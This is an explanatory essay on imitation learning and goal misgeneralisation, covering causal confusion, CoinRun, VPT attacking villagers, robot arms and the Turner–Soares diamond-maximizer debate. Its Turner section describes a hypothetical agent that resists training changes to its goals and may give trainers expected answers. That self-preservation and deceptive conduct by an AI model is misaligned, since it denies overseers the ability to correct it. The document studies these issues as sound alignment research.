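Many robot policies now predict a series of actions and carry out several of them before taking a new observation, which reduces compounding errors. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that on 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did just as well as one that carried out several. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what was visible ten steps earlier, perhaps because people take time to react. So a policy can sometimes do better without the latest observation.

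### Relying on the wrong cue

Extra information can do harm through causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but isn't the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that brakes when the light is on will match almost every frame of the recordings. But when that policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the designers cover the dashboard, the policy has to learn from the road and drives well.

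De Haan and colleagues created the same problem in the Atari game Pong by printing the player's previous action as a number in a corner of the screen. The policy that received this number predicted held-out play better than one that didn't, but it scored worse in the game. They also cite another team's experiment with driving in Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received a record of the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

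*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common version of this, in which a policy infers its previous action from recent observations and repeats it. Chopping a log takes 60 attack actions. A policy that always repeated its last action would get 59 of them right on a recording, but it would never start chopping in its own game. The early versions of VPT that hardly pressed any keys may have had this problem, since idle frames in human play often come one after another.

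DAgger can correct causal confusion because the expert labels situations in which the cue and the reason for the action don't occur together, such as when a pedestrian is ahead but the brake light is off. De Haan and colleagues suggest a less demanding method. They train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then find the best subset by letting the network play or by asking an expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. Both methods need information that the original recordings don't contain.

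Recent papers reach different conclusions about whether more data and larger networks would be enough. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained agents on more than 8,300 hours of human play in 3D games. In a simple test problem, more data and deeper networks made policies rely more on the real causes of actions, and the team found a similar trend in game-playing models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), by contrast, describes a robot policy that can fit part of its training target perfectly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. The paper also notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or a resource-intensive one such as DAgger.

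Both could be right, depending on how closely the cue follows the action. The brake light is off when the driver decides to brake, so every recorded stop contains a little evidence against using the light. A larger network with more data may learn from that evidence. But if a cue matches the action in every frame, more recordings of the same kind can't show that it is the wrong cue.

### Copying players who want different things

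Even a perfect copy of human play may not do what a designer wants, because it also copies people's varied goals. In Bleeding Edge, each team starts on a small island with three jump pads that lead to different parts of the main island, and players choose a pad partly according to where their opponents are. Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always took one particular pad.

Their base agent, which had copied 9,875 hours of play, reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 runs. It used all three pads and favoured the middle one, as human players do. The team thinks many of the failures came from differences between the recordings and the test, in which the agent always played the same character and started with no memory of earlier frames. The agent varies its choice of pad for another reason. If 40% of players in some situation head for the left pad, the cloning loss is lowest when the policy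 also goes left 40% of the time. More data would make this percentage more accurate, but wouldn't make the agent choose the same pad every time.

Always choosing the most likely action isn't a good solution either. It would tend to favour the most popular pad, even if the designer wanted a different one. It can also make the agent less capable. Amiranashvili and colleagues' Minecraft agent earned less reward when it always chose the most likely action than when it sampled actions from its learned probabilities.

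Jelley and colleagues first fine-tuned the base agent on the 300 direct runs, 100 for each pad. The fine-tuned agent reached a pad in 89% of its runs and went to the three pads more evenly. Next, they recorded the agent's own runs and used a program to compare them in pairs. The program ranked the chosen pad above the others, any pad above none, and a quick run above a slow one. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts from video how good a run is, and used its scores as the reward for RL.

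After 9,600 practice runs, the agent reached the left pad consistently, but the same training got it to the right pad only about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned agent had hardly ever gone right from the starting points on the right-hand side, and only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began there, so RL had little to strengthen. The team solved this by cloning the 20% of recorded runs that the reward model scored highest before starting RL. The agent then reached either pad in nearly 100% of runs when it was the target. The task takes only about ten seconds and the preferences came from a program, so human judgements of longer behaviour could be harder to learn from.

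The reward model can also rely on the wrong cue. One version used random image features instead of those the agent had learned. As the team gave it more comparisons, its accuracy at judging runs to the right-hand pad fell to about 20%. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to prefer short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad had begun.

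## When an agent stays skilled in a new setting, is it still after the right thing?

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues use the game to illustrate both kinds of failure. If they change the contrast of the picture, a trained agent loses its skill, which is a capability failure. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when they move the coin instead. The agent still dodges the enemies and jumps the obstacles, but it often runs past the coin to the end of the level.

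Goal misgeneralisation can do more damage than a loss of skill, because the agent competently pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past the obstacles and kept losing points, even though its past rewards were among its inputs. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned it a score of 0 or 1.

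The two failures may also need different remedies. Suppose an agent plans using a learned model of its world. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a better model would probably reduce capability failures, but if the agent had the wrong goal, a better model would help it pursue that goal more competently.

### Two rewards that agree until the test

Let R be the reward the agent trains on and R′ another reward, which it never receives. In CoinRun, the agent gets R for touching the coin and would get R′ for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, the same route leads to both. Koch, Langosco and colleagues explain in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the same team's paper, that goal misgeneralisation requires a stand-in like R′ that roughly matches R in training but differs from it in the new environment.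 The training levels must also be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in the new environment.

An agent that earns little R in the new environment might be pursuing R′, or it might be flailing. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that it took:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) · p(τ | d)

The sum for p_agt runs over possible goals, and p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent pursuing goal R, with some random moves mixed in, would take path τ. The sum for p_dev runs over "devices", which are fixed rules for reacting to what is immediately ahead, such as "turn left at a wall". The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone has watched the agent. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). If it earns little of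 that reward but p_dev(τ) is greater, it is a capability failure.

The team tested the formula on artificial paths through a grid of 400 squares. It gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths that led straight to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered after the starting point changed. Because a program generated the paths to fit these two descriptions, the test shows that the formula separates the two kinds of behaviour as intended, but not that the behaviour of trained networks falls clearly into one kind or the other.

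The team concedes that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments and that sensible weights are hard to choose. The weights could matter even in CoinRun, because "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" describes the agent about as well as "get to the end of the level", and it sounds more like a description of a device than of something with a goal.

Shah and colleagues avoid these calculations but add the requirement that an agent shows goal misgeneralisation only if it is capable of the intended goal in the new setting. By this they mean that a little further training would be enough for it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal, but the network doesn't have to contain anything that represents a goal.

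### What the CoinRun agent was pursuing

Koch and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of them and at the end of the level in the rest. They then tested every agent with the coin placed at random. Agents trained with a larger share of randomly placed coins ran past the coin to the end of the level less often. Even a small share helped a lot, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes 2% as enough to prevent the failure.

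The coin's random positions don't have to cover the whole level either. *coinrun videos*, a companion page to Shah and colleagues' paper, shows an agent that trained with the coin placed anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level. In testing, the agent went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where it had never appeared in training.

"Get to the end of the level" only roughly describes what the original agent was doing. Its network contains both a policy and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy. Koch and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimate when the agent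 was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. But the agent kept running right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to give high estimates near the wall and the policy had learned to move right, so the two parts of the network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

The agent may not even have registered the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a similar agent ask for help from one trained with randomly placed coins (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*). When uncertainty about what to do triggered the requests, most came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. The team then trained two networks in the test levels to decide when to ask. The network that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and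 never when it wasn't. The other, which saw only the agent's internal summary of the screen, asked 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without, and seemed to ask near ledges instead.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since many coins were on ledges and the second helper may have done well enough without looking for coins. But if they are right, the agent wasn't choosing the wall over the coin. It had never needed to tell a coin from the background during training. That makes it less clear that CoinRun meets Shah and colleagues' requirement, because an agent that can't detect coins might need more than a little training to start collecting them.

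### Why good behaviour in training can't settle the question

Suppose D is a complete record of what an agent did in training, and we want to know whether it was pursuing R or R′. By Bayes' rule,

p(R | D) / p(R′ | D) = [p(D | R) / p(D | R′)] · [p(R) / p(R′)]

If both goals call for the same action in every training situation, they predict the record equally well. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so the record doesn't change how likely we think one goal is relative to the other. To learn more, we would need to see the agent in a situation where the two goals call for different actions.

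Training has the same problem, because it can't penalise a policy for pursuing R′ if doing so never reduces reward. The outcome then depends on what the network learns most easily, and partly on chance. Koch and colleagues expect an agent to be more likely to learn a stand-in goal if it is simpler, more frequently rewarded or easier to predict than the real one. In their keys-and-chests game, for example, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and needs a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

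A few situations that separate the goals may not be enough to teach an agent the right one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this when the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels separates the goals. A policy that pursues only R′ loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is within α of the best policy's. Real training never finds the exact best policy. If it stops at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the one that pursues R′. The proof shows only that this can happen, so the team also trained agents in three small maze games.

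In the first game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the third is a new version of keys and chests. Agents given ordinary training on randomly generated levels kept pursuing a stand-in, such as the corner, instead of the intended goal. This continued until the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of levels in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

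Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned something between the two goals. It earned points for apples and lost points when a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields to destroy the monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still took fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Training had never rewarded it for picking up shields, but in 25 steps a policy that overvalued them did almost as well as one that didn't. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had practice without monsters and didn't have this problem.

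### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, so it seemed to have learned the colour rather than the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this using more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They first noticed that the comparison was flawed because the game shrinks the picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth. They redrew the objects and used a simpler maze, which cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

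They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trained on. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and were just as good at getting through the maze. When the test offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. A typical trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement, so the agents differed mostly in what they went for, not in skill.

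The likely reason is that the agent receives colour as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either of those two grids. Both work equally well in training, and the seed determines which one it uses. An agent that relies on the green grid has trouble with a red line but not with a green one. An apparent preference for a shape may therefore be a preference for one of the grids. This explains only part of the behaviour, because on plain black backgrounds an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

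Training with different random seeds also produced rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A researcher who trained ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

Colour doesn't always win. In mazes built by Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents, most of them on two goals in turn, and tested each on all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

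P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, for example, the agent should reach A first 88% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore acted much as if they ranked the objects outside their training, although nothing in training had required such consistency. But an agent might tell a high-scoring object apart from its training target and go to it anyway, or it might treat the object as the target because the two look alike. The same ambiguity arises in Minecraft.

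### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues studied the version of VPT trained with RL to get a diamond pickaxe. Vision networks often recognise objects by irrelevant features, so the researchers looked for something that VPT might treat as a tree. In an ordinary village, VPT sometimes treated villagers standing under leaves as trees and attacked them, but the villagers quickly ran away and VPT turned to other things.

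The team therefore removed the trunk of an oak tree and put a villager in brown clothes in its place, with leaves and some logs overhead. Four invisible blocks kept the villager from moving and VPT from getting any closer. VPT approached this "villager-tree" most of the time. In roughly 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

When VPT faces a real tree at close range, it often gives the attack action a probability above 99.99%. From further away, its choices vary more. With villager-trees at equal distances on its left and right, VPT went to each in about half of roughly 100 runs. In several runs it ignored both and ran to trees further off, and once it turned around and went away.

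As a simple fix, the team blocked any attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99%. VPT then left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but it got stuck trying to dig through the grass. This test was only preliminary, but it suggests that VPT gave a lower probability to attacking the villager than to attacking a tree.

Two smaller tests show how easily a few runs can mislead. In one, the team gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore earns 20 times as much reward as chopping the tree, but VPT normally starts a game by chopping trees. It chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second. Even a consistent choice of the tree would have been hard to interpret, because crafting a diamond pickaxe also requires wood.

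In the other test, VPT started with enough logs for a crafting table. In most episodes, it used the logs and carried on with the task. But on the first attempt, before the team had started recording, it ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the cursor, dropped them and went off to chop trees. It looked as if VPT could only continue from a situation it had reached by its usual routine, but the team ran more than 500 further episodes before seeing this behaviour again. If the true rate is about 1 in 500, the team had a 0.2% chance of seeing it on the first attempt.

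Jucys and colleagues ask readers to treat these tests "as anecdotes and not as proof of some mechanism of behavior". They studied one saved copy of one agent, which they compare to a biology lab with a single rat. They suspect that retraining VPT with another seed might change how it reacts to the villager, as it did for the maze agents. They also briefly tried STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written commands. Told to chop trees while in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. This might be a similar error, but village houses often contain logs, so it might also be a reasonable way to get wood.

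### A wrong goal or a mistaken villager?

Jucys and colleagues call the villager case goal misgeneralisation, but they also write that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree, which is a different explanation. If VPT is trying to get logs and takes the villager for a trunk, its goal is right but it has misidentified the villager. Alternatively, training may have taught VPT to attack brown upright things under leaves. Doing so would have produced logs in nearly every training game, but here it leads VPT to attack a villager. In that case, VPT would be doing what it learned to do, without misidentifying anything.

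Several details suggest that VPT mistook the villager for a tree. In one run, it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, and found nothing there. In a recorded run, it punched the villager for about three seconds, roughly the time it takes to chop a log, and then looked up to chop the logs above. Maps of which parts of the picture most affected its choices suggest that, from a distance, it relies more on a tree's leaves than on its trunk. One picture of the network's visual processing also showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. However, the 99% test suggests that VPT doesn't treat the two as identical, and when both were in view, it focused slightly more on the real tree.

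The definitions don't settle the matter. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward, but VPT was rewarded only for the items it obtained, so it lost nothing by killing a villager except a little time. People object to the killing for reasons that the reward didn't include. Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether VPT could easily learn to leave the villager and find a real tree, which would take an experiment to answer.

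Recent work on robot arms shows what such an experiment could look like. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which tests these models, found that they often reach for an object's position in training, even after somebody has moved the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked whether the models fail to find the object, or find it and reach for the old place anyway. They tested six models by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five nearly always closed the gripper at the old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but sometimes reached the object in its new position.

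In π0.5, the instruction affects the arm by two routes. It helps the network find the named object in the image, and it also influences the movements directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time and counted how often the arm reached the moved object in 200 attempts. They didn't count cases where the arm might have got there by habit.

| What the team blocked in π0.5 | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
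|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| The route through the image | 0 |
| The direct route | 64 |

So π0.5 can use the image to find the object, but the direct route often sends the arm to the old place. When the object was where it had been in training, blocking the direct route made little difference, and the arm still reached it in 199 of 200 attempts. In a related model, π0, the arm never reached for the moved object when either route was blocked, and other measurements suggested that the model no longer held information about where the named object was. Both models usually made the same error, but π0 seems unable to find the object, whereas π0.5 can often find it and still goes elsewhere.

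VPT receives no instruction, so researchers can't repeat this exact experiment on it, but they could use the same logic. They could first check whether VPT's internal activity differs reliably between villager-trees and real trees. If it doesn't, VPT can't tell them apart and is failing to recognize the villager. If it does, they could strengthen the part of the activity that marks a villager. If VPT then stopped attacking, that would suggest it had mistaken the villager for a trunk. If it continued, that would suggest it had learned to attack whatever stands where a trunk should be. Jucys and colleagues have already tried a crude version of the technique. When they added the activity caused by a picture of a tree and subtracted that of an empty field, VPT punched the air. When they did the reverse, it stood in front of a tree without punching it. But the first change also ruined VPT's ability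 to do other things, so the experiment would need a more precise way of altering the network.

A purely behavioural test would be to give VPT all the wood it could need before it meets the villager. If it attacks to get logs, it should stop attacking both real trees and the villager. If it keeps attacking both, the attack is probably a habit that no longer depends on needing wood. Each condition would take hundreds of episodes because VPT's actions vary from run to run.

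## Do goals learned early in training last?

VPT's training ended once the agent could make diamond pickaxes. If training had continued on harder tasks, whatever drew the agent to the villager under the leaves might have disappeared, or it might have stayed and affected what the agent learned next. This matters in practice to some AI safety researchers, who would like developers to be able to give an agent a good goal while it is still simple and have it keep that goal as it becomes more capable.

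### A plan for an AI that wants diamonds

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner described how this might work for a single goal, making lots of real diamonds. He picked this goal to avoid arguments about what people value while still testing whether developers can choose an AI's goal. In his story, an AI that kills everyone does not count as a failure, as long as it goes on to make diamonds.

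Turner's agent starts out much like VPT. A large network learns many concepts from broad data, including that of a diamond, and then learns to copy recorded human behaviour in simulated worlds. Some of the recordings show people walking to diamonds because they want them. The network then controls a robot, and RL begins with a reward for going near a diamond. Because the network already has a concept of a diamond and can already walk up to things, Turner expects RL to make the small change that connects the two, so that the agent goes to a diamond when one is near. He calls an influence like this, which affects decisions in some situations and not in others, a shard, which is roughly what people call a motive.

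An agent rewarded for approaching a diamond could instead learn to go to anything shiny, or to any gem, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go to the end of the level. In the training Turner imagines, the trainers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs, and penalise the agent for approaching. He imagines running between 50 and 1,000 trials, and hopes that the motive they strengthen most will depend on the concept of a diamond.

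These trials only help if the agent's behaviour reveals its goals. An agent that wanted shiny objects and understood its training could avoid the white object on purpose, to preserve its liking for shiny objects. Turner argues that an agent at this early stage can't do that. While it was learning by imitation, its actions had no effect on what it saw next, so it has had little practice at acting now for the sake of something later. It also doesn't know about the training process. If it walks up to the white object, something about the object attracts it, and the penalty weakens that attraction. This argument is plausible for a network like VPT. It is weaker for a network that has read a lot about machine learning before its first reward, although such a network might still be unable to act on what it knows.

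The tasks then get harder. The agent has to win chess games or solve difficult mazes, and every task ends with a diamond and a reward. Training will also produce motives for playing chess and solving mazes, but each of these helps in only some tasks, while wanting the diamond helps in all of them. Turner also expects the early motive to keep later ones weak. If wanting diamonds already gets the agent to the reward, a motive based on some other concept adds little, so training barely strengthens it. The trainers also offer choices such as two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five, and reward the agent for taking the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average. This is meant to make the agent want more diamonds instead of just the nearest one.

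Eventually the agent understands that training changes what it wants. It can predict that if it cared less about diamonds, it would make fewer of them, so from then on it avoids plans that would make it care less.

Turner admits that he made up many of the details. He thought that language models were a likelier route to very capable AI than RL, and he offered the story as a template that might work with good design choices, not as a forecast. By the end of the story, the agent wants diamonds, but it also wants power, reward, games and, weakly, human approval. Turner's open questions include how to make sure that the right concept and the right motive form at all, and whether the motive would survive a big change in how the agent understands itself, such as discovering that it runs on a server farm and not inside a robot.

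### What could go wrong with the plan

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to Turner in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that training centred on diamonds would produce only "an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds". To make it intelligent, developers would have to give it tasks that require thinking, and the rewards for those tasks would strengthen other motives, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

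Turner answered that his tasks do require thinking, because the trainers can put a diamond at the end of any difficult task with a clear finish. He agreed that the agent would develop other motives too, so the two disagree mainly about whether the diamond motive would remain dominant.

Soares also expected the agent to learn to want things that merely go along with diamonds, such as glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond. Turner asked why the agent would want these instead of diamonds, and not both. But he accepted that the right motive might not form properly, and called this a main way his story could go wrong. CoinRun shows that an agent can learn a stand-in for the real goal and perhaps not even notice the goal itself. But CoinRun's standard training included nothing like Turner's swaps, and moving the coin in a few percent of levels prevented most of the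 problem.

Commenters on Turner's proposal objected that the swaps depend on the person giving the rewards being able to recognise a diamond. Failing to reward the agent for a real diamond does little harm. But if a good fake fools the person into rewarding the agent for approaching it, a motive for things that look like diamonds earns reward whenever a motive for diamonds does, and sometimes for fakes as well. More trials wouldn't average these errors out, because the same kinds of fake would keep fooling people. VPT's phantom crafting came from a similar error, since its reward counted tables that the agent didn't have.

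Turner replied that the agent would already have a concept of a diamond when RL began, but would still have to learn what fools the person. He added that most of its rewards would come from tasks without fakes. He expected a motive for real diamonds to be among the agent's strongest, even if it also formed one for lookalikes.

How much the errors matter depends partly on how rewards strengthen a motive. Suppose the agent gets 500 rewards for real diamonds and 10 for fakes. If each reward adds the same amount of strength, the lookalike motive becomes 2% stronger than the diamond motive, and would still be 2% stronger after a hundred times as much training. If each reward instead multiplies a motive's strength by 1.01, the lookalike motive is about 10% stronger after the first 510 rewards and about 20,000 times stronger after 51,000. Turner expected something closer to the first pattern, and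 the commenter who pressed the objection expected something closer to the second. Neither had measurements, and the commenter later said the objection didn't depend on the exact pattern.

The same commenter noticed that the plan rewards the agent only for being near diamonds, never for making them. Such an agent might not think of making any, and might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner thought the agent would probably start making diamonds anyway, but agreed that the trainers could add a reward for making them.

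Soares's objection about reflection is harder to answer by changing the training. When people examine their own motives, it is hard to predict which ones they will keep. He gives the example of someone who really enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only slightly uneasy about it, yet may decide that the unease was right. Similarly, a strong desire for diamonds might not survive once the agent starts to think about what it wants.

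Turner answers that an agent choosing plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to would reject a plan to become an agent that makes none. He argues that the enjoyment in Soares's example may lose because other strong motives, such as kindness, directly oppose it. A motive for making staples, by contrast, would compete with diamond-making for materials and energy but wouldn't oppose the existence of diamonds, so the agent could divide its resources between the two.

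This answer depends on the motive for diamonds already being strong when reflection begins and on it influencing the reflection. One commenter under Soares's post doubted the second assumption. Seeing ice cream gives many people an urge to eat it, but they don't use that urge to decide how to live. Similarly, the agent might use the motives most closely tied to its planning, such as doing science or seeking power, to decide what to do about the others, and might treat its habit of walking up to diamonds as a quirk to work around. Another commenter suggested training the agent in reflection too, by rewarding it when it reflects and concludes that it wants more diamonds. But by then the agent might understand its training well enough to give the expected answer, and Turner's argument that it can't do this covers only the early stage.

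Other commenters discussed whether people are a precedent for early goals lasting. Natural selection favoured having children, and people still have them despite becoming far more knowledgeable and powerful. However, people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, partly because contraception lets them have sex without reproducing, and other motives then outweigh the desire for children. Many people still want children for their own sake. The comparison is loose, because natural selection changes a population over generations, while RL changes a single network. Still, it suggests that an early goal could survive but receive a much smaller share of an agent's effort.

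### Two goals in turn, in a maze

Nobody in this debate has run an experiment to settle whether goals learned early in training last, though Brown and Young's maze study comes closest so far. Outside their training, its agents acted much as if they ranked objects. Most of them had first learned to find one object and later learned to find another, so the ranking can show whether the first goal still affected their behavior.

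Each training maze is a grid of 8 by 8 squares, with walls on about a fifth of them and one goal object. The agent sees the whole maze as a picture. It gets 1 point for reaching the object, loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, and has 200 steps. The object is a cross, plus, ring or lozenge in black, blue or red, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object for another 3 million steps. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

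In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts. Some objects had a colour or shape that no training goal had. The researchers' scores were 89.73% accurate on held-out pairs, averaged over nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. This average excludes pairs where the agent had no clear favourite.

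To find out which features of the objects mattered to an agent, the researchers averaged its scores for all red objects, all crosses and so on. Shape usually mattered more than colour, as other researchers have found for this type of vision network. For example, an agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses. But there were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red lozenge that went mainly for red things. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too.

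The first goal still affected what agents valued after they were trained on a second. One agent first learned to find a blue lozenge, then learned to find a red cross. Afterwards it valued crosses, but it also valued lozenges and blue things far more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. To check this across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place. The first group valued the feature much more, even after three million steps of training on a second goal that lacked it. The comparison shows only that the preference was stronger than it would have been without the first stage, not that it kept its full strength.

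Early preferences also affected what the agents learned next. After training on a red lozenge and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This is probably because going to red things already earned the reward, so learning about crosses added little. Consistent with this explanation, many agents did badly for a while after the goal changed, but some showed no drop in performance because the new goal had a feature they already went for.

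The order of the goals matters when they share a feature. Crosses often scored much lower when the cross was in the second goal than when it was in the first. Swapping goals that shared no feature made no strong difference.

### Predicting what an agent will want

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences just from the sequence of goals it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten hidden numbers and simulates training on those.

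The method gives each feature a value. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If the object is alone in a maze, the chance that the agent reaches it before time runs out is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

Simulated training on that object changes the hidden numbers in whichever direction increases

J = p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of success. The second contains the entropy h(p), which is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The number τ sets the strength of this effect. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 − τv, so training raises the object's value until v reaches 1/τ.

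Suppose τ is 2/3, close to the best fit for the real agents. Training then stops when the goal has a value of 1.5, at which point the agent reaches it 82% of the time. Suppose also that every feature starts at zero, red and lozenge gain value at the same rate, and cross gains value twice as fast. If the agent trains only on a red cross, red gains 0.5 and cross gains 1.0.

If the agent first trains on a red lozenge, red and lozenge gain 0.75 each. When the goal changes to a red cross, the new object is already worth 0.75 because it is red. Training only has to add another 0.75, 0.25 to red and 0.5 to cross. The table also gives the result for the opposite order.

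| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of lozenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Red lozenge, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red lozenge | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, lozenge has kept its value, red is worth twice as much as it would be without the first stage, and cross half as much. When the maze contains a blue cross and a blue lozenge, the agent in the second row chooses the cross in 44% of the runs in which it reaches either one. The agent in the third row, which trained on the same two goals in the opposite order, chooses the cross in 62% of such runs.

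The full method has one more part, which lets training on one feature change the value of another:

v = φ · Sw

φ is a list of the object's features, w holds the ten hidden numbers, and S is a grid of weights that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much it affects the others. In the version fitted to the real agents, cross gains value about twice as fast as red, and training on a cross slightly lowers the value of rings. If the training maze also contains a worthless object, the method lowers the value of that object's features too. Turner's sapphires and chairs would have to work similarly.

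Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents, and compared the method with simpler versions of it. The errors in the table measure how far the predicted frequencies were from the observed ones, so a perfect prediction has an error of zero.

| Version | Correct favourite | Error on training sequences kept out of fitting | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
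| Full method | 87.7% | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 87.1% | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Treats every outcome as equally likely | None predicted | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The percentages cover pairs with a clear favourite and come from data used in the fitting. The full method's error was almost the same on new training sequences as on those it was fitted to, so it isn't just memorising them. It is less accurate when we compare the two objects directly, counting only the runs in which the agent reached one of them. It then predicts the favourite correctly 79% of the time.

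The version that uses only the last stage does much worse than the two that use every stage, further evidence that early training matters. But the version that ignores order does almost as well as the full method, and on new training sequences the difference is too small to be reliable. Order effects are real, but they explain little of the variation in the agents' goals. Brown and Young suggest their formula may not fully capture these effects. It assumes an object's value is a simple sum, so it can't represent an agent that likes red crosses but dislikes other red things and other crosses.

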